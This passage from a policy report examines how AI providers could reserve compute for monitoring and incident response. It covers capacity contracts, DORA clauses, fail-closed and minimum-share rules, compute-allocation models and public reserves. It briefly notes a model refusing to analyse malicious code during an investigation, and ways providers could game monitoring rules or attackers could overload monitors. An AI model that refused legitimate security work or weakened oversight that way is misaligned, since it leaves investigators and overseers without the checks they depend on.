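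In the model, the company should pay for readiness as long as the expected saving from being able to respond exceeds the fee. The best amount of capacity follows the newsvendor rule, with an extra term for the future value of capacity bought today.

Zhou and colleagues tested a policy based on these rules in simulated product launches. On average, it cost 65% less than buying all the capacity before launch and 7.9% less than paying for readiness at every review. They also tested it on about 1.4 million real requests to OpenAI models on Microsoft's cloud, divided into seven-day episodes. There the savings were 33% and 3.2%, respectively.

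A product manager can give up quick access when early sales are weak, but an attacker gives no such warning, so a safety team would usually have to pay for readiness all the time. In these tests, that wasn't much more expensive than carefully choosing when to pay for it, which is encouraging for safety teams.

The cheapest policy left about 9% of demand unserved in the test on real requests. Buying everything before launch left only about 1% unserved but cost 50% more. Zhou and colleagues set the penalty for unserved demand at ten per unit. If unserved demand means an unread warning about a cyberattack, the penalty should probably be much higher, and the more expensive policy could be better.

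A surge reserve can also combine contracts of different lengths. *Capacity Reservation for Intermittent Random Demand Surges* (Chen, Lei and Moinzadeh, 2021) studies a company that covers its normal demand with long contracts and adds supplementary ones for surges. It finds that longer supplementary contracts become more attractive when discounts are larger, cancellation is cheaper, or surges and the gaps between them last longer. This suggests using short contracts for a search that takes a few days.

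The published version of *Cost Optimization in Cloud Computing* adds that customers spend less on platforms that let them resell reservations than on platforms that only let them cancel, though a larger discount on reservations can make up the difference. AI chips don't yet have much of a resale market. According to BCG, buyers with too much capacity can do little except sell it back to the original supplier.

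*Supply Chain Planning for Random Demand Surges* (Huang, Song and Tong, 2016) compares keeping goods in stock with keeping the capacity to make more. The best mix depends on the costs of each and on how large and predictable the surges are, including how long they last and when they peak. Unused chip-hours can't be stored, but a provider can do some of the work early. If it summarises conversations as they happen, as Anthropic does, and indexes them, investigators have less to read after an incident. The paper's model doesn't cover AI monitoring, so this application is an inference.

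### What buyers can get today

The large cloud companies sell reservations but generally not the cheap options in the example. AWS's *Reserve compute capacity with EC2 On-Demand Capacity Reservations* describes two forms. An immediate reservation has no minimum term, and the customer can cancel it at any time, but it is available only if AWS has machines free that day. A reservation for a future date commits the customer for an agreed period, and AWS may charge for cancelling early. In AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, future reservations don't cover the P family of machines, which contains AWS's most powerful Nvidia chips.

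AWS accepts bookings five to 120 days ahead, according to *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (2025). Customers who want machines in high demand often have to negotiate with support staff, and frequently can't get everything they ask for. Google lets customers cancel a future reservation only until it locks, typically eight weeks before it begins. Microsoft's reservations are easier to cancel but lack some features, such as the option to place machines close together.

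AWS also sells reservations for blocks of AI chips on fixed dates. AWS's *Capacity Blocks pricing and billing* explains that the price depends on supply and demand at the time of booking, and that the customer pays up front. Booking before a shortage therefore protects a safety team from later price rises, but a team that books after an incident pays the price on that day.

Companies that rent access to models rather than chips can reserve capacity or pay as they go. OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* lists GPT-5.5 capacity in units of 50,000 input tokens a minute, at $750 a day each, with a 30-day minimum. A social network that wanted to recheck a billion tokens of old posts in one day would need 14 units, which would cost $315,000 for the 30 days. At the pay-as-you-go prices in OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*, reading the same text would cost about $12,500. Neither figure includes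 the cost of the model's answers.

Fast mode is far cheaper for this search, but OpenAI warns that in rare cases it may send traffic to the standard service if a customer's use rises too quickly. A search after an incident causes such a rise. OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* promises extra capacity even at peak times but excludes the discounted services for work that can wait.

Other companies sell similar products. AWS offers a Reserved tier for Amazon Bedrock at a fixed monthly price (*Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier*, 2025). Google Cloud recommends Provisioned Throughput for critical work that runs continuously (*Consumption options*). Mistral charges 75% more than its standard price for priority access and may need advance notice to provide more of it (*Priority Tier*).

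| Product | Shortest commitment | Drawback for a sudden investigation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Scale Tier | 30 days | A short search pays for a month |
| OpenAI Fast mode | None | A rapid rise may go to the standard service |
| AWS Bedrock Reserved tier | 1 month | Extra requests go to the standard service |
| Google Cloud Provisioned Throughput | 1 week | The customer has to commit in advance |
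| Anthropic Priority Tier | 1 month | No longer on sale |

Google Cloud's *Priority PayGo* explains that customers can send requests beyond their reserved capacity to the priority service instead of the standard one, but its *Purchase Provisioned Throughput* warns that they can't cancel an order during its term. Anthropic's remaining Priority Tier commitments don't cover its newest models. AWS lists no reserved capacity for any model on the bedrock-mantle endpoint, one of the ways customers connect to Bedrock. A company may therefore be unable to reserve the model it wants, however much it is willing to pay.

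Promised reliability also differs. AWS and Anthropic set a target of 99.5% uptime for their reserved products, which allows 3.6 hours of downtime in 30 days. OpenAI commits to 99.9% for Scale Tier and Fast mode, which allows 43 minutes. Customers usually receive a bill credit if such a commitment is missed. In the example, a full refund of the daily fee would return 1 to the provider, but without the chip the provider loses 6 and society loses 102.

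### What EU law requires in banks' contracts

European banks already have to negotiate over some of these problems. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) governs how financial companies manage their technology, and Article 30 lists what their contracts with technology suppliers must contain (EUR-Lex).

Every such contract must oblige the supplier to help when an incident affects its service, either free of charge or at a price agreed in advance, so the supplier can't wait until the bank is desperate to set a price. The price agreed in advance resembles the agreed price of use in a capacity option.

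The law requires more when a service supports a critical or important function. The contract must set precise performance targets and require the supplier to report anything that could seriously affect its ability to meet them. The supplier must test its emergency plans and allow the bank and its regulator to inspect it. If the contract ends, the supplier must continue the service for a transition period. Under Articles 28 and 29, the bank must also test its own plans for leaving the supplier and consider whether it could easily replace it.

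According to the introduction to the law, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 30 Key contractual provisions* (2022), contracts with banks covered by the EU's bank rescue rules should prevent suppliers from suspending or changing the service because of a restructuring, as long as the bank keeps paying. An AI provider in financial trouble would benefit from the same promise from its chip supplier.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) doesn't require a supplier to keep a particular amount of spare capacity, and it protects the services that banks buy, not the public. An AI provider that sells a model to a bank for a critical function has to accept the contract clauses DORA requires. But it could meet a response-time target by switching off some of its misuse checks, unless the bank has included those checks in the definition of the service.

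Under the law, banks and suppliers must also consider using standard clauses written by public authorities. A standard clause for safety capacity would save each customer from writing its own.

### What a safety-capacity clause would contain

The following draft is for a provider that rents chips from an outside supplier. It combines a capacity option with interruptible sales and includes several protections taken from DORA. The quantities are illustrative.

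1. The supplier keeps 460 chips of an agreed type available for the provider's safety work at all times.
2. The provider pays a fixed daily fee for each chip and a fixed additional price for each day of use. A shortage changes neither price.
3. The provider's head of incident response can call for the chips at any hour, without approval from sales or research managers.
4. The supplier delivers the first 100 chips within ten minutes and the rest within four hours.
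5. The provider uses the chips only for monitoring, incident response and safety testing. Between calls, the supplier may rent them to customers whose work can stop at two minutes' notice.
6. The number of chips rises every three months in line with the provider's traffic.
7. Twice a year, the provider calls for all the chips without warning and uses them to search old records.
8. The supplier immediately reports anything that could delay delivery.
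9. Both companies record every call, the delivery time and the work done, and show these records to an outside auditor.
10. The supplier continues the service during a restructuring as long as the provider pays.
11. The two companies give the auditor six months' notice before they reduce the reserve or end the agreement.

If the reserve grows in line with traffic, it won't shrink as a share of the business, as OpenAI's 20% promise could have done. The drills are meant to find problems unrelated to chips. Investigators might lack permission to read the old records, or the model they plan to use might refuse to analyse malicious code, as happened at Hugging Face. Investigators should therefore complete a real search in each drill rather than just switch the machines on.

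Investigating an incident takes people as well as chips. The provider could pay a security company a retainer to supply investigators at short notice, which would work like a capacity option for staff. The provider should ask how many other AI companies the same investigators have promised to help.

The clause also depends on who can enforce it. If the provider wants to save the fee and the supplier wants to rent the chips to someone else, they can agree to drop the clause after giving notice. A large customer or an insurer could make this harder by requiring the provider to maintain the reserve under a separate contract with them. Such a requirement would be the main way to bind a company such as Google by private contract, because Google owns most of its chips and has no outside supplier to hold it to the promise.

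## Legal minimums and rules that cut service first

A provider and its supplier can agree to cancel a contract, even one that protects other people, but they can't cancel a law. This is one reason to think that law, or a policy the provider can't quietly change, should specify in advance what gets cut when chips run short.

A law that requires safety checks also binds competitors, so no provider can win customers by dropping its checks. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to serve customers. Without a law, a rival that dropped similar checks could serve almost a quarter more customers with the same chips. The careful provider would then lose business and might drop its checks too. A law can also protect people who have no contract with any AI company.

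The law could set a minimum amount of safety capacity that a provider may not move to other uses. It could also fix the order of cuts. For example, a provider might have to keep monitoring running throughout while it first pauses experiments and training runs, then postpones batch jobs and limits free use, and slows service for paying customers only as a last resort.

### Three ways to write the rule

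Lawmakers could require a minimum share of compute for safety work or a minimum level of performance, such as the proportion of traffic the provider checks or the longest time a flagged conversation may wait for review. Or they could adopt a fail-closed rule, which slows or stops a service when its monitoring is not working.

Suppose a provider has 100 units of compute. Serving one unit of traffic takes one unit of compute, and monitoring it takes another 0.03. If the provider monitors everything, it can serve 100 ÷ 1.03, or about 97 units of traffic, and monitoring uses the remaining 3 units of compute.

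The provider then rents more chips, and its pool grows to 133 units. The monitoring budget stays at three units, so the provider serves 130 units of traffic. Three units of monitoring can check only 100 of those, so coverage falls to 77%. Checking everything would have taken about 3.9 units and reduced the traffic served by less than 1%, to about 129 units.

A law that required a fixed 3 units of safety compute would allow this, but one that required 3% of the pool would not, because the required amount would grow with the pool. A percentage can also become too small, for example if customers start using agents whose work takes longer to read. The table compares both laws with a rule that the provider must check all its traffic.

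| Situation | Fixed 3 units | 3% of the pool | Check all traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pool of 100, each check takes 0.03 | 97 served, all checked | 97 served, all checked | 97 served, all checked |
| Pool of 133, each check takes 0.03 | 130 served, 77% checked | 129 served, all checked | 129 served, all checked |
| Pool of 133, each check takes 0.06 | 130 served, 38% checked | 129 served, 52% checked | 125 served, all checked |
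| Pool of 133, each check takes 0.01 | 130 served, all checked | 129 served, all checked | 132 served, all checked |

The performance rule does best in every row because the provider has to find whatever compute the checks need and can use the rest for customers. In the last row, the 3% rule leaves about two-thirds of the safety compute idle.

Performance is hard to define. A provider could check all its traffic with a monitor that misses most attacks, so the rule also needs a minimum detection rate, perhaps measured with planted test cases. It needs a time limit too, because a provider can check all its traffic and still act on the results later and later. If 100 flagged conversations arrive each day and the provider can review only 80, then after ten days 200 are waiting and a new one waits two and a half days.

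A strict fail-closed rule limits a provider's service to the amount of traffic its monitor can check. If a fault halves that amount, from 129 units to about 65, the provider has to cut its service to 65 units until it repairs the monitor.

This makes it expensive to take chips from monitoring. At 0.03 per check, one chip-hour of monitoring covers about 33 chip-hours of service. At the earlier busy-day price of $4.08 an hour, a provider that took one chip-hour from monitoring and sold it would earn $4.08 but lose about $136 in other sales. It would therefore keep the monitor running even if it cared nothing about the harm.

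The synchronous filter described earlier already fails closed for a single answer, because no text goes out until the filter has scanned it. A fail-closed rule for review after the fact would need a trigger, such as a maximum waiting time. If items had waited more than 24 hours for review, the provider might have to stop accepting new agent tasks until it caught up.

### People who depend on the service

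Slowing a service can also hurt people. A hospital may use a model to sort urgent referrals, and a blind person may use one to read letters. A security team may need one during the same attack that has overloaded the provider's monitor.

A strict fail-closed rule is an effective threat, but carrying it out can do more harm than good. If an hour of monitoring covers 33 hours of service and prevents $10 of expected harm, stopping that service gives up $136 of service to avoid the $10 of harm. The real loss may be larger, because the price doesn't reflect what the service is worth to people who badly need it but can't pay more. On these numbers, stopping the service makes sense only if an unmonitored hour of it would do more than $4.08 of expected harm.

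The rule should therefore depend on the traffic. Suppose 20 of the 129 units involve biology, cybersecurity or agents with access to outside systems. The faulty monitor can check all 20 and about 41% of the rest, so nobody has to lose service. The provider would have to refuse requests only if the monitor could check fewer than 20 units, and then it could refuse the dangerous ones left unchecked. This rule works only if the provider sorts the traffic correctly, and attackers will try to make dangerous requests look ordinary.

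A chip shortage should rarely force a large AI developer to choose between monitoring and serving customers. By the earlier estimates, serving paying customers uses at most 27% of Anthropic's compute, while training, research and internal use take about 66%. Checks that add 3% to the compute used for serving would need about 0.8% of the total. Anthropic could free that much by cutting training, research and internal use by about 1.2%, so a law that made it cut research before monitoring would barely affect customers in the short run. A company that only runs other developers' models has no such research to cut, so it would have to rent more chips or limit service to its customers.

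### Should customers or research give up compute?

Safety research needs far more compute than these checks, so it matters more which other uses lose compute to supply it. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who decides how one AI company divides its chips between customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models more powerful. At the start, capability research gets 50% of the compute, customers get 45% and safety research gets 5%.

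The model covers a period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work. With the starting shares, this takes 18 months. The company's total compute doubles every six months. The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI, and the monthly risk of this is:

monthly risk = (a + b × pace of progress) × e^(−S)

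Here a is the danger from using a model of the current capability, b is the danger added by each step towards a stronger model, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the risk from then on.

More compute for safety research makes S grow faster, but with diminishing returns. Compared with the starting allocation, the speed of learning is:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

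Half of the learning continues without any compute set aside for it, for example because the company learns from models already in use. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Taking the extra compute from customers reduces their service but keeps progress in capabilities on schedule. Taking it from capability research slows that progress. Halving the research share, for example, delays the end of the period by 4.1 months. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives, but it also means living longer with each dangerous model. Customers also get better models later.

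The better choice depends on how many of the research chips customers can use when capability research stops at the end of the period. If they can use all of them immediately, their share of compute jumps from 45% to 95%. They lose a lot if that jump is delayed, so it is better for them to give up some compute now. If they can't use the freed chips, they lose much less from a delay, and capability research should give up compute as well. In the main scenario, the two choices break even when the customer share after the period ends is 63.5%.

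The break-even point also depends on how much compute research starts with. When research has a large share, moving one percentage point to safety causes less delay. Gan finds that above a research share of about 64%, compute for safety should come from capability research, regardless of how much customers can use. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that compute for extra safety work there should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and internal work, so the true research share could be below the break-even point.

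Gan's main risk figures are based on the assumption that customers may lose services worth 11.5% of what they would otherwise receive during the period. If the company raises the safety share to 14.8% throughout and takes the compute from customers, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%. If it does most of the extra safety work early, with the same total loss to customers, the chance falls to 51%. Allowing cuts to capability research as well lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point. Cutting research helps more when customers have to give up much more, because each further chip taken from them hurts them more than the last.

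All of these percentages depend on assumed hazards. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts and policy proposals about AI. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40%, another figure from that example. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the best rule that takes computing power from customers reduces it to about 14%. Whether to take computing power from customers or from research doesn't depend on which starting risk is used, but does depend on how much customers value additional service. If additional service has sharply diminishing returns, the computing power should come from research in every case.

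The results of Gan's model don't apply to live monitoring. The model favours doing safety research early because the knowledge gained continues to protect people later. A monitoring check does nothing for later traffic, so monitoring has to grow with traffic. Gan also counts risk over 18 months, whereas a shortage can weaken monitoring in an afternoon.

### Proposals for minimum shares

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that the US government require companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to certain uses. In its main example, companies would use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Companies could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside safety organisations.

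The 70% minimum is meant to slow down AI development, and it would give customers more compute. At Anthropic, it would multiply paying customers' share by at least 2.6. Capability research would lose nearly all of its compute.

The publication requirement is meant to stop companies from passing off capability research as safety research. A company that used its safety compute to make models more powerful would pay the whole cost and have to publish the results for its competitors to use. The AI Futures Project would set the minimum at about 5% of compute at first, let companies keep some code secret, and raise the minimum once this produced useful safety work. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check how much compute went to safety.

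Live monitoring is hard to classify under this scheme because a company can't publish its customers' private conversations. If regulators counted monitoring as neither customer service nor published research, it would have to share the remaining 5% with capability research. In the example above, monitoring needed about 3% of the pool. A minimum for safety research could therefore leave too little computing power for monitoring, unless the law set a minimum for monitoring too.

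Gan notes that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Those budgets include salaries as well as chips, so the third is not strictly a share of compute. To get a compute share, the table applies the third to the part of Anthropic's compute bill that goes to training, research and internal use, which is roughly two-thirds of the total.

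| | Safety research as a share of all compute |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic in one week of July 2026, rough estimate | 4% |
| AI Futures Project, trial stage | 5–20% |
| Gan's constant share, paid for by customers | 14.8% |
| A third of research budgets, converted | 22% |
| AI Futures Project, full proposal | 25% |

All of these except the bottom of the trial range would mean several times as much safety research as Anthropic seems to do now. None is based on a measurement of how much is needed. Their effect would also depend heavily on whether the amount grew with the company's compute, as with OpenAI's 20% promise.

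The Institute for Progress (IFP) suggests a conditional rule instead. Regulators would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources from that research to customers, safety work or protecting society from AI's effects. A company below the threshold would stay free to use its resources as it chose, but no minimum would protect its monitoring in an ordinary shortage.

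### What present rules require

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), comes closest to a rule about safety capacity. Companies that sign it agree that their management bodies will oversee the allocation of resources to the people responsible for managing severe risks. These resources must include staff, money, information and computing power, in amounts "appropriate for the systemic risks" of the companies' models. Signatories also promise suitable resources for tracking and reporting serious incidents. The code gives no figures, so a provider and a regulator could disagree about what is appropriate in a shortage.

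Other parts of the code could help protect monitoring. As part of one accepted way to assign responsibility, a company can put a senior executive who isn't responsible for research or products in charge of monitoring how it manages risk. That executive could object if a sales manager wanted to take the chips that run the monitor.

Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office a report that explains why a model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions they would stop being acceptable. The provider writes the list of conditions, so it can choose whether to include a fall in monitoring coverage. If the provider included this condition and coverage then fell, it would have to revise the report within a reasonable time and show the AI Office the new version.

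The Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is one way to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer applies safeguards and responds to critical incidents, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers must report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not make materially misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks.

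The California law lets developers decide what to promise and sets no minimum for safety compute. If a developer promised to check all its high-risk traffic, that would become legally binding. But the developer can change its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. It could weaken the promise at the start of a shortage and announce this four weeks later, when the shortage might be over. The framework also only has to cover the risk of disasters that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage, so a developer can leave out most everyday fraud monitoring.

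New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. None of these duties requires developers to set aside chips for safety work.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use. An internal team must make sure the monitoring is "operating as intended" (The Tribune, *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*). An outside auditor also assesses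 this, and an independent board committee oversees the results.

A monitor without enough chips is arguably not operating as intended, so an honest internal team should report it to the board committee. But Trump called the accord only "morally binding", and National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it has no penalties and names no agency to supervise it. Gan points out that the accord reserves no compute for safety research and doesn't say whether that compute should come from customers or capability research.

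Companies' own safety policies contain something closer to a fail-closed rule. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies as of December 2025. Nine set conditions for halting a model's release, and eight set conditions for halting its development. As METR describes them, these conditions apply when a model becomes dangerous before the company has suitable safeguards. They don't clearly cover a model that had good monitoring when it was released in January and lost a third of that monitoring in June. METR's list of nine common elements includes neither a minimum amount of safety compute nor a rule for what to cut first.

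*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores seven of twelve companies 0% for involving internal auditors, who in other dangerous industries help stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. It also warns that the frameworks leave so much to the companies' discretion that regulators can't verify much of what the companies promise.

None of these laws, codes and agreements appears to require a set amount of compute for safety work or specify what a provider must cut first. The EU code and the California law could still hold a provider accountable for a cut, but mostly after it has happened.

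### The case against fixed minimums

Requiring a fixed share of compute can penalise developers for making safety work more efficient. If a law had required classifiers to use at least 10% of the compute for serving customers, Anthropic could have complied with its 2025 classifiers but not with their more efficient successors, which need only about 1%. It would have had to give the new classifiers extra work to reach the minimum. A minimum share for safety work as a whole is less wasteful, since researchers can use chips that monitoring no longer needs.

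Companies can also meet a minimum by relabeling capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two, which makes it hard for a regulator to tell them apart. It proposes requiring companies to publish their experiments, but a company may then avoid running them on its most advanced systems, which would make the safety research less relevant to the models that matter most.

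Providers can also game performance rules. A provider with a long review queue can shorten it by raising the threshold for flagging a conversation instead of reviewing more. Under a fail-closed rule, staff who discover a fault in the monitor have a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it would interrupt the service.

A fail-closed rule also gives attackers a way to shut down a service for everyone. In the earlier example of checking in stages, the second stage needed ten times as much compute when the share of suspicious traffic rose from 2% to 20%. An attacker could send so many suspicious but harmless requests that the monitor fell behind and the provider had to cut off its customers. The provider would need to limit the accounts sending those requests before cutting off everyone, which is another reason not to make the rule automatic for all traffic.

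A constant share is also unlikely to be right at every stage of AI development, though its critics disagree about why. The AI Futures Project says a constant limit on capability research adds most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. It would rather slow down later, when the danger is greater and smarter AI can help with safety work. Under Gan's model, it is better to cut capability research mostly at the start, because an early delay postpones every later step and gives safety knowledge longer to build up. Much of the disagreement depends on whether safety research becomes more productive as AI improves, which it doesn't in Gan's main scenario.

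Uncertainty about the productivity of safety research does little to weaken the case for fixed shares, unless that research also improves capabilities. Gan tested rules chosen in advance against 13 assumptions about how safety research works. In the ten where safety research didn't also improve capabilities, the rule chosen in advance came within 0.15 percentage points of the best constant shares Gan tested, with the same 11.5% loss to customers. In the other three, the gap was as large as 5.9 points, even if customers could use all the freed chips.

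An alternative to minimum shares is a cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) compares the two. Fixed shares make the dates of new capabilities predictable but leave the risk dependent on how well safety research works, whereas a cap makes the risk predictable but not the dates. In Gan's scenario, the final model needs at least 17.2 months of safety research to meet the cap, even if all compute goes to that research. If safety research were half as productive, the model would need about 34 months, but the regulator allows only 30 for the whole period.

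A risk cap also depends on someone estimating the risk correctly, and companies will press the assessors for low estimates. The AI Futures Project prefers a cap in principle but admits that a government could use one to punish a company it dislikes. Compute shares apply equally to every company, and cheating on them is easier to prove. These are good reasons to use crude rules when the regulator is inexperienced or the public doesn't trust it.

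The argument for flexibility is strongest for incident response. A provider that has just discovered a break-in may need to move chips, people and even part of its monitoring to the investigation for a few days, which a rigid rule could prevent. One remedy is a short waiver that lets the provider fall below the minimum for up to 48 hours if it records the reason, keeps the unchecked conversations and reviews them afterwards.

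Checking the skipped traffic later would take little compute. If the provider with 133 units of compute left 30 units of traffic unchecked on each of two days, it could later read all 60 using 1.8 units of compute for one day, about 1.4% of its pool. But late review can't stop an attack that has already happened, so the waiver shouldn't cover the most dangerous traffic.

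## Public reserves and emergency priority

A legal minimum for safety compute can stop a provider from moving that compute elsewhere, but it is a poor way to prepare for a disaster that may happen once in ten years. A minimum large enough for that disaster would leave chips idle for most of the decade. The provider would pay for them, but most of the benefit would go to other people.

In the earlier example of a capacity option, the provider reserved 139 chips when 461 would have been best for everyone. No single customer has much reason to pay for the other 322, because each gets only a small part of the benefit. A government can collect the money from everyone who gains.

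A government could own or rent a reserve of compute, pay companies to stand ready to supply it, or use legal power to have an urgent order filled first. Governments have tried versions of all three, mostly outside AI.

### A public compute reserve

In March 2020, US agencies, companies and universities formed a consortium to pool their supercomputers for COVID-19 research. Within a week it had a working process for allocating computer time, partly because it borrowed the National Science Foundation's system for reviewing proposals. By October 2021 it had 43 members and had supported more than 100 projects, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021). Its machines could perform over 600,000 trillion calculations a second (600 petaflops), roughly the peak output of 9,000 H100 chips by the high-precision measure used for supercomputers.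 By comparison, Google's 2026 deal with SpaceX covered 110,000 Nvidia chips.

The consortium had no spare machines, so its work delayed other science. The National Science and Technology Council therefore proposed a permanent reserve. Before any emergency, a small office would sign agreements with agencies, universities and cloud companies, and write down the conditions for activating the reserve. In a crisis, a separate federal body would approve the activation. Researchers would then submit proposals, and the office would match them to suitable machines. The office would also run at least one drill a year.

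The office and its software would cost about $4 million a year. The larger expense is extra capacity, which the Council put at 20% of what an agency already spends on computing. An agency that planned to buy 1,000 chips might buy 1,200 and use them all for its normal work. In return, it would have to hand over far more than the extra 200 in an emergency.

Three years later the reserve still did not exist. In August 2024, 20 experts, mostly from government, discussed how it might respond to a gas leak in Chesapeake Bay and an eruption of Mount Rainier. Cohen and Patel (2024), in *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*, found that it was undecided whether the reserve would help with operations, such as planning evacuation routes, or only with research. Participants thought agencies could solve the technical problems fairly quickly, but getting the legal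 authority to share machines could take months, even in a crisis. NITRD, the federal computing research programme that runs the reserve's pilot office, lists a workshop in March 2025 as the office's latest activity.

The design would also work poorly for an AI incident. Users have to submit proposals and plan to release their data and code publicly. An investigator reading private conversations can't release that data and may not have time for a proposal review. The Council listed cybersecurity among the needs that the COVID-19 model could not meet, because that model supported only publishable research. The National AI Research Resource, a separate US pilot that gives researchers access to computing, also allocates time through applications.

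A reserve built for AI incidents would cost far more than $4 million. By the earlier estimates for Anthropic, keeping enough chips ready all year to read 30 days of records within a week would cost about $1.5 billion, or about $110 million with the two-stage search. Several providers could share the reserve if their incidents didn't coincide.

A free public reserve might also add no protection. In the example, the provider wants 139 chips in total, whoever supplies them. If the government offers 100 chips and charges only for use, the provider can cut its own reserve to 39. The public has then paid for 100 chips, but the total is still 139. To prevent this, the government could admit only providers that keep an agreed reserve of their own.

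### Paying companies to stand ready

A standby contract works like a capacity option, except that the government pays the fee and decides when there is an emergency. Some electricity systems pay power stations in a similar way.

In the example, the government could get the provider to reserve 461 chips by paying 96% of the daily fee on every chip above 139. The provider would pay the remaining 0.04 per chip. This equals the expected daily saving from the last chip, which has a 1% chance of being needed and would save the provider 4 if it were. The subsidy would cost about 309 a day. But the government has to know that the provider would have bought 139 chips anyway. A provider that convinced officials it would have bought none would receive about 442 a day for reserving the same 461 chips.

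US experience with medical supplies suggests that getting a company to deliver is harder than setting the fee. In 2010 the health department gave Newport Medical Instruments, a small Californian company, a $6.1 million contract to design a portable ventilator. It was to cost less than $3,000, while hospital models often cost about $10,000, and the government hoped to buy up to 40,000. Newport delivered three prototypes in 2011.

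In May 2012 Covidien, a large company that already sold ventilators, agreed to buy Newport for about $100 million. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that Covidien then asked for more money and a higher price, and that the government paid about $1.4 million more. In 2014 Covidien asked to leave the contract, complaining that it was not profitable enough, and the government agreed. The national stockpile had not received any ventilators under the contract. Some officials and rival executives suspected that Covidien had bought Newport to protect its more expensive models. Medtronic, which later bought Covidien, disputed this and said the prototype did not meet the government's requirements.

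The government started again with Philips in 2014. Regulators approved the new design in 2019 and the government ordered 10,000, but none had arrived when the pandemic began.

Emergent BioSolutions had a contract to provide manufacturing capacity rather than a product. In 2012 the health department agreed to pay it about $163 million to expand a factory in Baltimore and keep it ready to make vaccines in a pandemic. In 2020 the department placed another order worth about $628 million, mostly to reserve space for COVID-19 vaccines. A government review in June 2020 warned of problems with staff training and quality control.

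In early 2021 Emergent contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's, which it was making in the same factory, ruining up to 15 million doses. Production stopped in April and resumed in the summer. The government and Emergent ended the contract in November. House investigators reported in May 2022 that quality problems had led to the destruction of nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine, and that the government had paid Emergent about $330 million.

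A standby contract for compute would need protection against both kinds of failure. After a takeover, the new owner should have to keep the promise or repay the money. The government should also withhold part of the fee until the provider passes a drill. Drills are easier with compute than with vaccines, because a provider can search a month of old records over a weekend, while a factory needs weeks to make and test a batch. The drill should be a complete search, as in the earlier draft clause, because Emergent had a building, equipment and a paying customer and still failed.

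### Moving an order to the front of the queue

The third instrument, the Defense Production Act, adds no capacity. Congress passed it in 1950 after North Korea invaded South Korea. It lets the president give contracts he considers necessary for national defence priority over others, and allocate materials, services and facilities. Counsel Stack's *Priority in contracts and orders* gives the text of these provisions.

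The Commerce Department runs the system for most industrial goods and services. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System Program (DPAS)*, Commerce lets the defence, energy, health and homeland security departments place priority orders themselves, along with the General Services Administration, which buys supplies for the government.

An authorised official writes a priority rating, either DO or the higher DX, and a delivery date on an ordinary purchase order. The supplier normally has to accept the order. If it can't fill both a rated order and an unrated one on time, it must delay the unrated one, and a DX order goes ahead of a DO order. The supplier passes the rating on to its own suppliers so that a missing part doesn't delay the order. It may not charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order. The Act protects the supplier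 from paying damages to customers whose orders were delayed because it complied.

These ratings are routine. *Defense Production Act*, a report by the US government's auditor, GAO, counts more than 2.5 million of them between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, or almost 1,000 a day. The Defense Department, for example, uses them for military aircraft and ships. Over the same period, agencies made 222 investments, worth about $3.2 billion, under another part of the Act to expand domestic production.

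A rating doesn't eliminate the time a supplier needs to start production. In April 2020 the health department placed a $489 million rated order with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators. General Motors had to set up production first, and it finished delivering them around the end of August, months after the first wave of COVID-19 had peaked. Cloud compute could arrive much faster because the machines are already running.

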